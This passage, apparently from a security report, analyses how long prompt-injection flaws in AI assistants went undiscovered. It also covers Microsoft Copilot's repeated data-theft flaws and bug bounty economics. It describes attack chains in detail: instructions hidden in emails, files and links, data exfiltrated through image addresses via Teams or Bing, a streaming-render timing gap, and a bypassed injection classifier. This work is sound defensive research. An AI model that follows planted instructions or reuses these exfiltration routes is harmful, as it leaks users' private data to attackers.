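| Comet, Perplexity's browser | 9 July 2025* | 25 July 2025* | Partly, 13 Aug 2025* | Brave | 16* |
| ChatGPT agent mode | 17 July 2025* | 4 Aug 2025 | Mid-Aug 2025 | Aurascape | 18* |
| Atlassian's MCP server | 1 May 2025* | 19 June 2025* | Not known | Cato Networks | 49* |
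| ChatGPT Deep Research (ShadowLeak) | 2 Feb 2025* | 18 June 2025* | Early Aug 2025* | Radware | 136* |
| MCP support in Cursor, a code editor (CurXecute) | 29 Jan 2025* | 7 July 2025* | 29 July 2025* | Aim Labs | 159* |
| Slack AI | 14 Feb 2024 | 14 Aug 2024 | Vendor disputed the flaw | PromptArmor | 182 |
| Agentforce, Salesforce's agents (ForcedLeak) | 25 Oct 2024* | 28 July 2025* | 8 Sept 2025* | Noma Security | 276* |
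| GitLab Duo Chat | 18 Apr 2024 | 12 Feb 2025 | By 22 May 2025 | Legit Security | 300 |
| GitHub Copilot Chat (CamoLeak) | By 16 June 2024* | June 2025 | By 14 Aug 2025 | Legit Security | 364* |
| Rovo, prompt in a link (RovoBlast) | 9 Oct 2024* | 4 Nov 2025 | 8 July 2026 | loacker | 391* |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | 1 Nov 2023* | Jan 2025* | May 2025* | Aim Labs | 441* |
| Rovo, instructions in a file | 9 Oct 2024* | 23 May 2026 | Open on 5 Aug 2026 | PromptArmor | 591* |
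| ChatGPT, prompt in a link | Not known | 15 Apr 2025 | Not known | Tenable | Not known |
| Gemini Enterprise (GeminiJack) | Not known | Mid-2025* | Not known | Noma Security | Not known |
| Microsoft Copilot (Reprompt) | Not known | Jan 2026 | Not known | Varonis | Not known |
| ChatGPT Workspace Agents (AgentForger) | Not known | 4 June 2026 | 8 June 2026 | Zenity Labs | Not known |
| Grok, leak of chats | Not known | June 2026 | Open on 20 Aug 2026 | Adversa | Not known |
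| Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant | Not known | July 2026* | Not known | Manifold Security | Not known |

The latent period is unknown for six of the 21 cases because the flawed part has no reliable start date. One of these is GeminiJack, which Noma Security apparently found before Google launched the affected product under its present name, so counting from that launch would give a negative number.

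### Flaws that never made the news

These cases are unusual because they all became public. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes flaws in AI agents that the three companies paid people for finding but didn't publish advisories about. This table can't include such flaws if the finders also keep quiet. It also leaves out flaws that attackers found and kept to themselves.

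Published cases probably also over-represent very quick finds, because a researcher who breaks a product the day after its launch makes news. A flaw found after 300 days gets an ordinary bug report, and usually nobody works out how long after launch it was found. No one can estimate the size of this bias from the published cases.

The inclusion rule excludes flaws that only the vendor found, so the table can't show whether outsiders find flaws faster than vendors' own testers. The Machine Herald (2026), a secondary source, reports a ChatGPT flaw that outside researchers described and OpenAI patched on 20 February 2026. OpenAI said it had already identified the underlying problem internally. If vendors also found some of the tabulated flaws before outsiders did, the true latent periods for those flaws were shorter than the table shows.

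The table also omits products that researchers examined without finding a flaw, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a new assistant is to have a serious flaw on the day it launches.

### How far the median moves

Cursor is the median of the 15 cases, at 159 days. Its start date is among the least certain in the table, but the next shorter and longer cases lasted 136 and 182 days, so correcting that date alone could not move the median outside that range. Only Slack AI and GitLab Duo Chat have firm start and end dates.

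Splitting the cases by launch year changes the answer far more than any correction of a date would.

| Products launched in | Cases | Median latent period | Range | Median if only flaws found in the first 300 days count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 or 2024 | 7 | 364 days | 182 to 591 | 276 days (3 cases) |
| 2025 or 2026 | 8 | 17 days | 1 to 159 | 17 days (8 cases) |

Right truncation contributes to this difference. The last column reduces its effect by counting only the first 300 days, which every product among the 15 had completed by 5 December 2026. The difference remains, but three cases are very few to compare with eight.

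A likely reason is that more people were looking for flaws, and by 2025 researchers had a stock of prompt injection methods to try on each new agent. But the table also makes the older products look worse than they were, because it contains only some of their flaws. For example, it lists a Copilot Chat flaw from June 2025 but omits another that Willison had described a year earlier.

Claude for Chrome, one of the newer products, is probably an exception too. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how any other browser extension could take control of it. The assistant waited for the user to click before running one of nine built-in tasks, but it never checked that the click was real. Anthropic reportedly began piloting the product in August 2025. The flaw lasted about eleven months if it was there from the start, or less if the built-in tasks were added later.

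The results also depend on the choice of start date. A second rule uses the latest date that could reasonably count, either a wider release of the product or the arrival of the ability that the attack exploited. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported the general availability of Slack AI on 18 April 2024, which cuts its latent period from 182 days to 118. ChatGPT's Deep Research, which browses and writes reports, could not read Gmail until about 4 June 2025. ShadowLeak, which Radware reported on 18 June, stole data from Gmail, so its latent period falls from 136 days to 14. GitLab Duo Chat's also falls to 118 days. These three changes lower the median of the 15 cases from 159 days to 118. The other 12 keep their original dates because no later start is known, so a full recalculation might lower the median further.

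GitLab's case has the best records and can be dated in four ways.

| The clock starts with | Date | Latent period |
|---|---|---|
| First features under the name GitLab Duo | June 2023 | About 608 days |
| Beta of Duo Chat, in version 16.6 | 16 November 2023* | 454 days* |
| General availability, in version 16.11 | 18 April 2024 | 300 days |
| Duo Chat can read merge requests, in version 17.5 | 17 October 2024* | 118 days* |

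The first date comes from The Hacker News' *GitLab Duo Vulnerability Enabled Attackers to Hijack AI Responses with Hidden Prompts* (2025), but it is too early for this flaw because the chat assistant didn't exist yet. The version numbers come from GitLab's release list and documentation. A merge request is a proposed change to a project's code that colleagues review before accepting. Legit Security demonstrated the flaw by stealing code from a private merge request, so the last row fits that demonstration best.

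A feedback log at GitLab supports the late date. On 26 March 2024, a user asked Duo Chat to check a merge request for vulnerabilities. The assistant replied that it had no access to merge requests but could read issues, the notes in which teams discuss bugs and plans. Legit Security says the same technique could steal confidential issues. No public record shows whether the other parts of the flaw were already in place in early 2024. If they were, a version of the attack would have worked months before the one the researchers demonstrated, and 300 or even 454 days would be the better answer.

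### Two groups, or one long spread?

Five of the 15 flaws went unnoticed for at most 18 days, and nine for more than four months. Only the flaw in Atlassian's MCP server falls between. The flaws seem to form two groups, those that someone finds almost at once and those that last until someone happens to look in the right place.

Of the 15 flaws in this table, five were found in the first 18 days and one between then and day 136. If people found flaws at a constant rate, the probability that a flaw is still unfound after t days would be e^(−t/m), where m is the average latent period, 195 days in this table. At that rate, one or two of the 15 would be found in the first 18 days and about six between then and day 136.

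The comparison exaggerates the split, because the boundaries of 18 and 136 days come from the same data. The split is also weaker under the second rule for start dates, which makes ShadowLeak the sixth early find and puts Slack AI and GitLab Duo Chat in the gap, at 118 days each. The cluster of very quick finds appears under both rules, but the gap after it does not. The safer reading is that some flaws come to light almost immediately and the rest are spread over a year and a half, with no clear boundary.

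All five products in the early cluster are agents that an individual could download or get with a personal subscription. The flaws that took longest to find, from Slack AI downwards in the table, are in assistants built into workplace software. Testing these may require a company account, colleagues' data to target and sometimes an expensive plan. For example, a curious outsider was unlikely to have both GitLab's Ultimate tier and its Duo Enterprise add-on, which were required to ask Duo Chat about a merge request, according to GitLab's documentation.

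But access varies with launch year in these 15 cases. The workplace assistants mostly date from 2023 and 2024, and the personal agents from 2025 and 2026. There are too few cases to separate the two explanations.

### Found in two days: Gemini CLI

Google released Gemini CLI on 25 June 2025, and the security company Tracebit reported a serious flaw in it two days later. Gemini CLI is a coding agent that programmers run from the command line. It can read a project's files and run commands on the programmer's computer after asking for permission.

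To avoid repeated approval requests, the agent let users approve a type of command for the rest of the session. But its check on later commands was too loose, so if a line began like an approved, harmless command, the agent would run the whole line without asking, even if it also contained a harmful command. Text hidden in a file that describes a project could steer the model into writing such a line, and the harmful part could be hidden from the user's view. A programmer who used the agent to inspect a stranger's code could therefore have passwords or other secrets stolen without noticing.

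Google first treated the report as minor, then moved it to its most urgent category and shipped a fix on 25 July.

Several things made this flaw easy to see early. Anyone could install the program for free and read its source code. Prompt injection was well known, and a permission check is an obvious place to test an agent that runs commands. Tracebit didn't need a customer account or anyone else's data, because its researchers could act as both attacker and victim on one computer.

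A flaw found early can also be minor. ChatGPT's agent mode gives the model a temporary computer in the cloud, where it can run code and browse. OECD's *OpenAI CEO Warns of ChatGPT Agent Data Disclosure Risks* (2025) records that by 21 July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was urging users to limit the agent's access to personal email. On 4 August, Aurascape told OpenAI that it had found a way to manipulate the temporary computer and bypass safeguards. OpenAI patched the flaw within two weeks, according to TechIntelPro's *Aurascape Aura Labs Resolves ChatGPT Agent Mode Vulnerability* (2025). Aurascape said the problem stayed inside a single user's session and exposed no customer data. The median gives this case the same weight as EchoLeak.

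### Found after ten months: GitLab Duo Chat

GitLab is a service on which programmers store code and review one another's changes. Its assistant, Duo Chat, answers questions about a project. Legit Security's researchers first hid instructions in source code, and the assistant followed them. It also followed instructions hidden in commit messages and in the descriptions and comments attached to issues and merge requests. Duo Chat read the whole context of a page to give useful answers, so it also read whatever a stranger had written there.

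This let an attacker influence the answers but not get data out. The researchers found a way to do that after noticing a word change style on screen while an answer was still appearing. They concluded that the browser was formatting the text line by line, before enough had arrived to distinguish code from ordinary text. Raw HTML, the language of web pages, could therefore become active if it arrived at the right moment.

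As a defence against this, GitLab passed each answer through DOMPurify, a widely used filter that removes dangerous HTML such as scripts. By default, the filter allows images, forms and links because they are harmless on most websites. But if an assistant can read private data, an image alone can carry stolen text out.

Duo Chat had the same permissions as its user, so instructions hidden in a public project could make it fetch code from the user's private project and put that code into an image address. The user only had to ask an ordinary question about the public project.

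Each part of the design was reasonable on its own. An assistant needs context, users expect answers to appear as the model writes them, and a standard filter is better than a home-made one. A tester who checked the filter for scripts would have found that it worked. Someone who planted instructions but didn't look for a way to get data out would have seen a misleading answer and might have rated the problem as minor. Only the combination made the theft possible, and part of it was added after launch. GitLab's *Support Merge Requests as context for Duo Chat responses* explains that users had asked for the assistant to be aware of merge requests. InfoQ (2024) described the result that December as a way to review code faster. Legit Security reported the flaw about two months later.

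Still, the combination was not new. In June 2024 Willison had called the Copilot Chat flaw another example of "the same vulnerability we see time and time again". He listed earlier examples in ChatGPT, Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q and Google NotebookLM. All met his three conditions for data theft, and in each case data could leave through images loaded from outside. GitHub fixed the Copilot Chat flaw by blocking images from untrusted domains. Four months later, GitLab gave Duo Chat access to merge requests. After Legit Security's report, GitLab adopted much the same fix, blocking images and forms that point outside its own domain. The flaw was hard to see in the product's details, but the public examples were a good reason to look for it.

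### Late finds that followed an earlier warning

CamoLeak lasted at least a year partly because GitHub had already closed the easier route by blocking images from unknown addresses, so an attacker needed an address that Copilot Chat allowed. In June 2025, Legit Security found a way to send stolen data through GitHub's own infrastructure. GitHub then stopped Copilot Chat from displaying any images, a change that BeyondMachines' *CamoLeak* dates to 14 August 2025 at the latest. The details became public on 8 October, according to OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025). The 364 days in the table therefore include the time someone needed to invent a way round a defence, which makes them a weaker sign of poor testing than a first flaw that goes unnoticed for a year.

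Late adoption by many customers also partly explains Rovo's long latent periods. In August 2025, about ten months after Rovo's general release, *Evaluating Rovo?* (Pieterse, 2025), a post on Atlassian's forum, reported that many customers were considering it for the first time. Fewer people may therefore have been using or testing the product for much of the 391 days before the RovoBlast report.

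The delay after the report is easier to judge. loacker told Atlassian about RovoBlast on 4 November 2025. Bugcrowd, which runs Atlassian's bug bounty, lists the report as assessed and rewarded with $6,000 on 6 January 2026, and the flaw as fixed on 8 July, 246 days after the report. Meanwhile PromptArmor had reported the second flaw, which needed no malicious link. Instructions hidden in an uploaded file could make Rovo send tickets and documents to an attacker's website. This worked even when a company had switched off web search, because Rovo could still use its tool for opening web addresses. Atlassian thanked PromptArmor and assigned a case number, but had sent nothing further by 5 August, when PromptArmor published. The Hacker News (2026) noted that neither account specifies whether the July repair also affected the second flaw.

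RovoBlast belongs to a class of attacks that had been public for some time. Some assistants accept a question as part of a web address, so a link can open the chat with the question already filled in. If the assistant also submits the question automatically, anyone who sends the link can give it instructions in the victim's name. Tenable reported this problem in ChatGPT on 15 April 2025, and OpenAI responded by adding protections against automatic submission.

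OpenAI later released Workspace Agents, which lets companies build agents that work in their email, calendars and chat. Zenity Labs found that the page for building a new agent accepted instructions from a link and carried them out immediately. In the researchers' test, one click created an agent with access to accounts the victim had already connected, turned off the requirement to approve outgoing email, and set the agent to check for new instructions every five minutes. OpenAI fixed the flaw four days after it was reported on 4 June 2026, the fastest repair in the table among those with known dates. The latent period is unknown because there is no launch date for the product, and it may have been short. But OpenAI had received a report from Tenable about the same class of attack in another part of ChatGPT 415 days earlier.

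## Repeated flaws in Microsoft Copilot, 2025 to 2026

By August 2026 researchers had reported five sets of flaws in Microsoft's Copilot assistants, including EchoLeak and Reprompt from the table of dated cases. Each set let an attacker steal a user's data with one click or none. Microsoft fixed them all. Unlike a single case, the series shows what researchers found after each repair.

Two products share the name Copilot. Copilot Personal is a free assistant for consumers that can read a user's past chats and any accounts the user connects, such as Gmail. Microsoft 365 Copilot is for organisations and can search an employee's work email, calendar, files and chats. Fixing a flaw in one product doesn't necessarily fix it in the other.

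| Flaw | Product | How instructions got in | How data got out | Reported | Fixed | Report-to-fix time, in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 | Email | Image loaded through Teams | Jan 2025 | May 2025 | 90 to 150 |
| Reprompt | Personal | Link | Web address that Copilot opened | 31 Aug 2025 | 13 Jan 2026 | 135 |
| CoSnitch | Personal | Link | Web address that Copilot opened | Dec 2025 | 18 Aug 2026 | 230 to 260 |
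| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 | Link | Image loaded through Bing | Not known | By mid-June 2026 | Not known |
| ReLeak, code | Microsoft 365 | Email | Code that Copilot ran | 29 July to 20 Aug 2026 | 17 Sept 2026 | 28 to 50 |
| ReLeak, files | Microsoft 365 | Email | Link in a file that Copilot saved | 29 July to 20 Aug 2026 | 11 Nov 2026 | 83 to 105 |
| ReLeak, images | Microsoft 365 | Email | Image loaded through Bing | 29 July to 20 Aug 2026 | 15 Nov 2026 | 87 to 109 |

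The last column gives the shortest and longest possible times where the exact day of a report or fix is unknown. The dates for Reprompt come from Red Hot Cyber, which show it was fixed in January 2026. The earlier table wrongly gives that month as the discovery date, based on Varonis's later post on RovoBlast.

### EchoLeak: four defences, each with a gap

In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) describes how his team at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, stole data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending one email, which the victim didn't have to open. When the victim later asked Copilot a work question, it searched the mailbox for relevant text, retrieved the attacker's email and followed the instructions in it.

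The attack had to get past four of Microsoft's defences. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injections, but the researchers worded their instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but missed links written in a less common format. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one of those sites, a Teams service, would fetch any address passed to it. Copilot normally cited the emails it used, but the attacker's email contained an instruction not to.

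The researchers improved the attack in stages. Their first version needed the victim to click a link. The second loaded an image automatically, but only worked if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. The third used the Teams service and needed no action from the victim. If the researchers had stopped at the first version, they would have reported a less serious flaw, and Microsoft could have fixed it without fixing the other two.

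EchoLeak's latent period in the earlier table, 441 days, is provisional. Details of the flaw became public in June 2025, a month after the fix. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) analysed why the defences failed and recommended a stricter list of approved sites, among other measures. The list Ravia published also included Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

### Reprompt and CoSnitch: links to the consumer assistant

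The Reprompt attack on Copilot Personal used the same kind of link as RovoBlast. Tenable had reported this type of attack in ChatGPT 138 days before Varonis reported Reprompt to Microsoft. The attacker's question told Copilot to open a web address containing the user's data, which sent the data to whoever ran the site.

Copilot had a safeguard that removed sensitive data from web addresses. According to Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026), the safeguard checked only the first request, so a repeated request went through. Varonis guessed that Microsoft had limited the check to keep the assistant fast. After the victim's first click, the attacker's server could keep sending new instructions, even if the victim closed the chat. Nobody has published the date on which Copilot began to submit questions from links, so it is unknown how long the flaw went unnoticed.

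In December 2025, while Reprompt was still unfixed, Varonis reported CoSnitch. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) explains that an ordinary link filled in the question, but the user still had to press Enter. An undocumented setting in the link removed that step. As in Reprompt, the data then left through a web address that Copilot opened. The researchers also found that a malicious web page could plant lasting instructions in Copilot's memory when a user asked Copilot to summarize the page.

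The researchers learned about the undocumented setting from Copilot itself. They asked why a link could not run a question automatically, then based each new question on the previous answer. One answer included the setting's name and a list of the protections that were supposed to have disabled it. The researchers then built a link that used the setting, and it worked. This test mattered as much as the conversation because a model's description of its own product can be wrong.

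Microsoft already had the CoSnitch report when it repaired Reprompt, so CoSnitch did not originate as a way round that repair. Copilot Personal remained open to theft by a single click for another 217 days. A short latent period does little to protect users if the repair takes this long.

Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-24301 Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* credits Lior Adar of Varonis, Spandan Pokhrel, and Anshuman Goel of Microsoft with the discovery. This looks like rediscovery, although the three may have found different parts of the chain. It doesn't list when each person reported or found the flaw. If Goel or Pokhrel found it before Varonis, the discovery date is earlier than December 2025.

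### SearchLeak: the same kind of link in the enterprise product

Varonis next tried the link method on the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, writes that the team was surprised that it worked, since the enterprise product was supposed to have stronger protections.

An attacker needed two more weaknesses to get data out. Copilot neutralised the HTML in an answer only after it had finished writing, but the browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so an image could load before the protection took effect. The list of approved sites should still have stopped the image from reaching the attacker, but it included Bing. Bing's image search fetches pictures from any address it receives, so it passed the stolen data on.

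All three parts of the attack had precedents. Varonis had told Microsoft about the link method in August 2025. EchoLeak had already passed data through an approved Microsoft service. Legit Security had exploited a similar timing gap in GitLab Duo Chat in early 2025. The combination was new, but a tester with a list of known attacks could have tried each part.

Microsoft assigned SearchLeak a CVE number on 4 June 2026, 142 days after it fixed Reprompt. Taler doesn't say when the flaw was reported, so how much of that time Microsoft spent on a repair is unknown. The latent period is also unknown, because there is no public record of when the search page began to accept instructions from links.

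### ReLeak: back to email

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the team that had found EchoLeak became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026, the team published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents as a sequel to EchoLeak. Each began with an email that the victim didn't need to open. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's defences against prompt injection stopped none of them.

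The attacks differed in how the data got out. One used an image that the browser loaded through Bing. Another made Copilot save a document containing a link with the stolen data in its address. Microsoft's servers followed the link while processing the file, one to eight minutes after the chat had ended, even if nobody opened the document. The third used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs programs in an isolated environment called a sandbox. Microsoft promised in its documentation that no network traffic could leave the sandbox, but the researchers sent data straight to an outside server.

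Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, reports that AI agents helped with the search by writing test cases, analysing Copilot's refusals and adjusting the next attempts under the team's direction. This could greatly reduce the work of looking for variants, though there is no figure for how much work the agents saved and no account of which attacks the team would have missed without them.

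The image attack combined EchoLeak's way in with SearchLeak's way out. Antipov notes that SearchLeak needed at least one click, while the new attack needed none. Cato sent its first ReLeak report 55 days after SearchLeak received its CVE number. If Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak by changing how Copilot handled links or displayed answers, an attacker who found another way in could still have used Bing.

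The researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made", Faisal reports. Cato sells protection for AI assistants, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. But the attacks worked, which supports the narrower claim that Copilot still could not reliably separate instructions from the text it was reading. They don't show that breaking into Copilot was as easy as before, because the team had an extra year of experience and help from AI agents. It may have become harder for a newcomer.

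### The age of an attack class

Because an attack class outlasts each repair, it makes sense to measure its latent period as well as that of each flaw. Suppose flaw i reaches users on date aᵢ and somebody discovers it on date bᵢ. For all the known flaws of one class in a product, the latent period of the class is

L = max(bᵢ) − min(aᵢ),

which runs from the introduction of the earliest flaw to the discovery of the latest.

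By definition, L can't be shorter than the latent period of any single flaw. For flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let text from an outsider make the assistant send out a user's data, L is 1,023 days. It runs from 1 November 2023, the provisional start date for EchoLeak, to the last ReLeak report on 20 August 2026. EchoLeak's latent period accounts for 441 of those days. As far as the public record shows, Microsoft knew about the class for the other 582 days but not about all the ways to exploit it.

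The 1,023 days are a minimum, since another variant would extend the period. An attacker may not have been able to steal data on every one of those days, because there may have been gaps between the repair of one flaw and the arrival of the next.

New flaws also appear because attackers can recombine parts of earlier ones. Researchers have published two ways to get instructions into Microsoft 365 Copilot (an email and a link) and four ways to get data out (Teams, Bing, background processing of files, and the code interpreter), counting only the final version of EchoLeak. That makes eight possible pairs. Five appear in the table, and some of the other three may never have worked. Closing one way out removes at most two pairs, and a new feature that opens another can add two. Ending the series would take a design change that stops untrusted text from directing the assistant's access to private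 data.

Reports also arrived faster than Microsoft closed them. For more than fourteen months, from 31 August 2025 to 15 November 2026, at least one reported flaw in the table was unfixed at any given time. This combines the two products, so neither one necessarily had an unfixed flaw for the whole period.

### Which severity rating to believe

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores a flaw from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker can exploit it and how much harm could follow. Microsoft also applies its own severity labels, the highest of which is "critical". The two ratings often differ for flaws in Copilot.

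Microsoft called SearchLeak critical, as The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* points out, but also gave it a CVSS score of 6.5, or medium. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) contrasts that score with Varonis calling the flaw critical, but the disagreement is mostly between the two scales Microsoft used.

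The US National Vulnerability Database scored SearchLeak at 7.5, according to Expert Insights and The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). The database's analysts assumed that the victim need not do anything, whereas Microsoft scored the flaw lower because the victim had to click a link. The Next Web also found a score of 6.5 in the database, so the entry may have changed. Microsoft was right that the attack needed a click, but the link led to a real Microsoft address, so persuading someone to click it would not have been hard.

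CoSnitch needed a click as well, but Microsoft scored it 8.8 because it judged that an attacker could also alter data and disrupt the service. This consumer flaw scored 2.3 points higher than SearchLeak, which exposed a company's mail and files. EchoLeak, which needed no click, scored 9.3. Microsoft labelled ReLeak's code-interpreter flaw critical, and its CVSS score rose from 7.4 to 8.6 on review. The scores for the other two ReLeak flaws were not yet public in early December 2026.

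### Heavy scrutiny and new features

The five disclosures don't prove that Copilot is less secure than its rivals. Copilot is a widely used product from a large company, and Microsoft pays outsiders for valid reports. Only two research teams made all five disclosures, and both returned to a product they already understood. An assistant without a similar series of disclosures may have had fewer skilled people looking at it.

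Microsoft also discloses more flaws than it used to. Rewterz's *Critical Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Expose Data* (2026) lists three other flaws in Copilot products that the company disclosed on 7 May 2026 under its policy of issuing CVE records for cloud services. In *The November 2026 Security Update Review*, Childs (2026) counted about 1,400 new CVE records that Microsoft released across all its products in October 2026, and about 1,090 in November. At that volume, several flaws in one popular assistant are not surprising.

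New features also explain part of the series, because Copilot's ability to write files and run code gave researchers new ways to extract data. If Microsoft added these abilities after it fixed EchoLeak, the matching ReLeak flaws could not have been present in 2025, and their latent periods may have been short. Nobody outside Microsoft can calculate those periods without dates for the vulnerable versions.

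This explanation doesn't fit the image attack nearly as well. Copilot could already display images in 2025, and Bing was already on the approved list. Heavy scrutiny explains why people found the flaws, but not why parts of earlier attacks still worked. Some of the repetition reflects who was looking for flaws, because researchers tend to retry methods that have worked for them. Even so, those methods should have been among the first Microsoft tested after each repair.

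There is no public evidence that criminals used any of the five flaws. Microsoft said that EchoLeak had affected no customers, according to Ravia, and its advisory for CoSnitch lists no exploitation. The Next Web reports the same for SearchLeak, and Cato knew of no real attacks using ReLeak. Microsoft runs the servers, so it is best placed to check, but these attacks are hard to detect. Varonis found that CoSnitch's outgoing requests looked like those for any other page Copilot opened, and Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log had a separate gap until August 2025. The lack of known victims is good evidence against large-scale theft, but much weaker evidence against a few careful attacks.

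## What outsiders find

Two research teams, both at companies that sell security products, found all five sets of Copilot flaws. Other outsiders have different motives and access. Bounty hunters look for flaws where vendors pay for them, ordinary users usually find flaws by accident, and attackers want flaws they can exploit before anyone notices.

### Security firms and independent researchers

Companies found 20 of the 21 flaws in the earlier table of dated cases. The other, RovoBlast, was reported by loacker through Atlassian's bug bounty. Most of the companies sell security products, so finding a flaw in a well-known assistant is good advertising for them. Brave, which reported the flaw in Perplexity's Comet, makes a competing browser.

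The table exaggerates the firms' share, because it leaves out bounty hunters who take the money and say nothing.

Researchers at these firms usually have the same access as a customer. They can't read a hosted product's code, but they can open two accounts and play the attacker in one and the victim in the other. A salaried team can also spend weeks turning a partial attack into a complete one, as Aim Labs did when it changed EchoLeak so that the victim no longer had to click.

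Nearly all the flaws that outside firms publish let an attacker steal data or take control of an agent, because these make the best demonstrations. Planted text that only makes a summary wrong is easier to produce, but a firm has little reason to write about it. The write-ups are therefore a good source on how an attack works and when the firm reported it, but a much weaker one on how serious a typical flaw in an AI product is.

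Security firms normally wait until the vendor has fixed a flaw before publishing it, but they don't need the vendor's permission. PromptArmor published a flaw it found in Rovo 74 days after reporting it, when the flaw still hadn't been fixed.

### Bounty hunters and what they earn

A bounty hunter earns money only if the vendor accepts the report, and so has reason to look for flaws that the rules clearly cover. Many programmes also ask finders to stay silent until the vendor agrees to publication. If the vendor never agrees, other outsiders see the flaw only as part of an annual total.

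Microsoft has published the largest of these totals. It paid 562 researchers more than $20 million in the year to June 2026, compared with $17 million for 344 researchers the year before, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. Abdullahi (2026), in *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million*, gives 2,531 eligible reports for the latest year, and Digitpatrox gives 1,469 for the year before. The number of researchers rose by 63% and the number of reports by 72%. Most of the growth in reports came from additional researchers, since reports per researcher rose only from 4.3 to 4.5. The average payment per eligible report fell from about $11,600 to $7,900.

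It is unclear how much of the $20 million was for flaws in AI products, because ITPro gives no separate figure. The closest available figures are from Microsoft's live hacking contest, Zero Day Quest, which drew nearly 700 reports and gave out $2.3 million in awards. But those figures cover cloud services as well as AI, and so does the count of more than 80 high-impact flaws in Windpress' *Zero Day Quest 2026*.

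Google paid over $17 million to more than 700 researchers in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* reports that about $890,000 of this, or roughly 5%, was for AI flaws. Google opened a separate AI programme only in October 2025, so the share might be larger over a full year of the programme.

At an invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025, participants submitted more than 70 reports on Google's AI products and earned over $400,000, or about $5,700 per report. A similar event for Google's cloud services paid about $12,300 per report. The AI flaws may have been less harmful, or Google may have set lower rewards for them. In both cases, AI products' 5% share of the reward money is not a reliable measure of their share of the flaws.

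The next table lists the highest rewards in several programmes. The figures for OpenAI come from Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) and from Quinn. Those for the other companies come from SecurityWeek, Microsoft and Anthropic.

| Programme | Highest reward | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | An exceptional critical flaw |
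| OpenAI, safety | $7,500 | A safety flaw, such as a way to hijack an agent |
| Google, AI products | $20,000 | An attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, February to March 2026 | $30,000 | A flaw found by an invited participant in Zero Day Quest |
| Anthropic, early 2025 | $25,000 | A universal jailbreak of an unreleased safeguard |

OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026. On average, the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled. An ordinary critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT earns at most $30,000 before bonuses, so few people will receive $172,000.

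Anthropic's programme paid for universal jailbreaks, which most bounties exclude. These get past a model's safety measures across many topics, and the company wanted to find any that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Invited testers had access to the safeguard before its release. Any flaw they found then had a latent period of zero because no user had received the flawed version.

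Two recent changes could help people find flaws in new products sooner. Microsoft (2025) made all its online services eligible for bounties by default, including new ones from the day of release. OpenAI plans short campaigns that offer extra money to people who test newly launched features. GitLab Duo Chat shows why testing new features could help, since the feature that completed the attack on it arrived six months after the assistant's general release.

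### Why a programme needs newcomers

A bounty programme can receive fewer reports even though its product still has plenty of flaws. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other companies. Most programmes had a rush of valid reports within weeks of opening, followed by a long decline. On average, the rate of valid reports was proportional to t^(−0.4), where t is the time since opening, so a programme would receive about a fifth as many in its 52nd week as in its first.

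The researchers' explanation starts with the individual hunter. After each find, the chance that the same person finds another flaw is multiplied by a constant β, which is less than one. The probability that a hunter stops after exactly k further finds is then

P(k) = βᵏ(1 − β),

and the expected number of further finds is β/(1 − β). If β is 0.8, for example, someone who has found one flaw can expect to find four more. Rewards do rise for later finds, but not fast enough to make up for the falling odds. Hunters therefore do better by moving to a programme that has just opened, and a new one opened on HackerOne about every two months.

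Each newcomer starts at the beginning of this curve. The researchers draw on an older theory that each tester has a different mix of skills and habits, and so tries things nobody else has tried. In their data, the number of flaws found rose more than proportionally with the number of participants. This doesn't prove that adding people causes the extra finds, because a product with many easy flaws also attracts more people. But Microsoft's latest figures show a similar pattern: both reports and the number of people submitting them increased, while reports per person changed little.

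OpenAI opened its first bug bounty in April 2023, and hunters found 14 flaws within 24 hours (Pringle, 2023, *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’*). ChatGPT had been public for more than four months by then. Some of the flaws could have been there the whole time, so the rush probably had more to do with a lack of organised searching before April than with how hard the flaws were to find.

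The decline in finds after a rush is also ambiguous, since the easy flaws may be gone or the hunters may have left. A vendor citing a quiet bounty programme as evidence of security would therefore need to show that skilled people were still looking. Twitter's programme is an exception to this decline, as its rate of finds stayed almost constant.

### What the rules leave out

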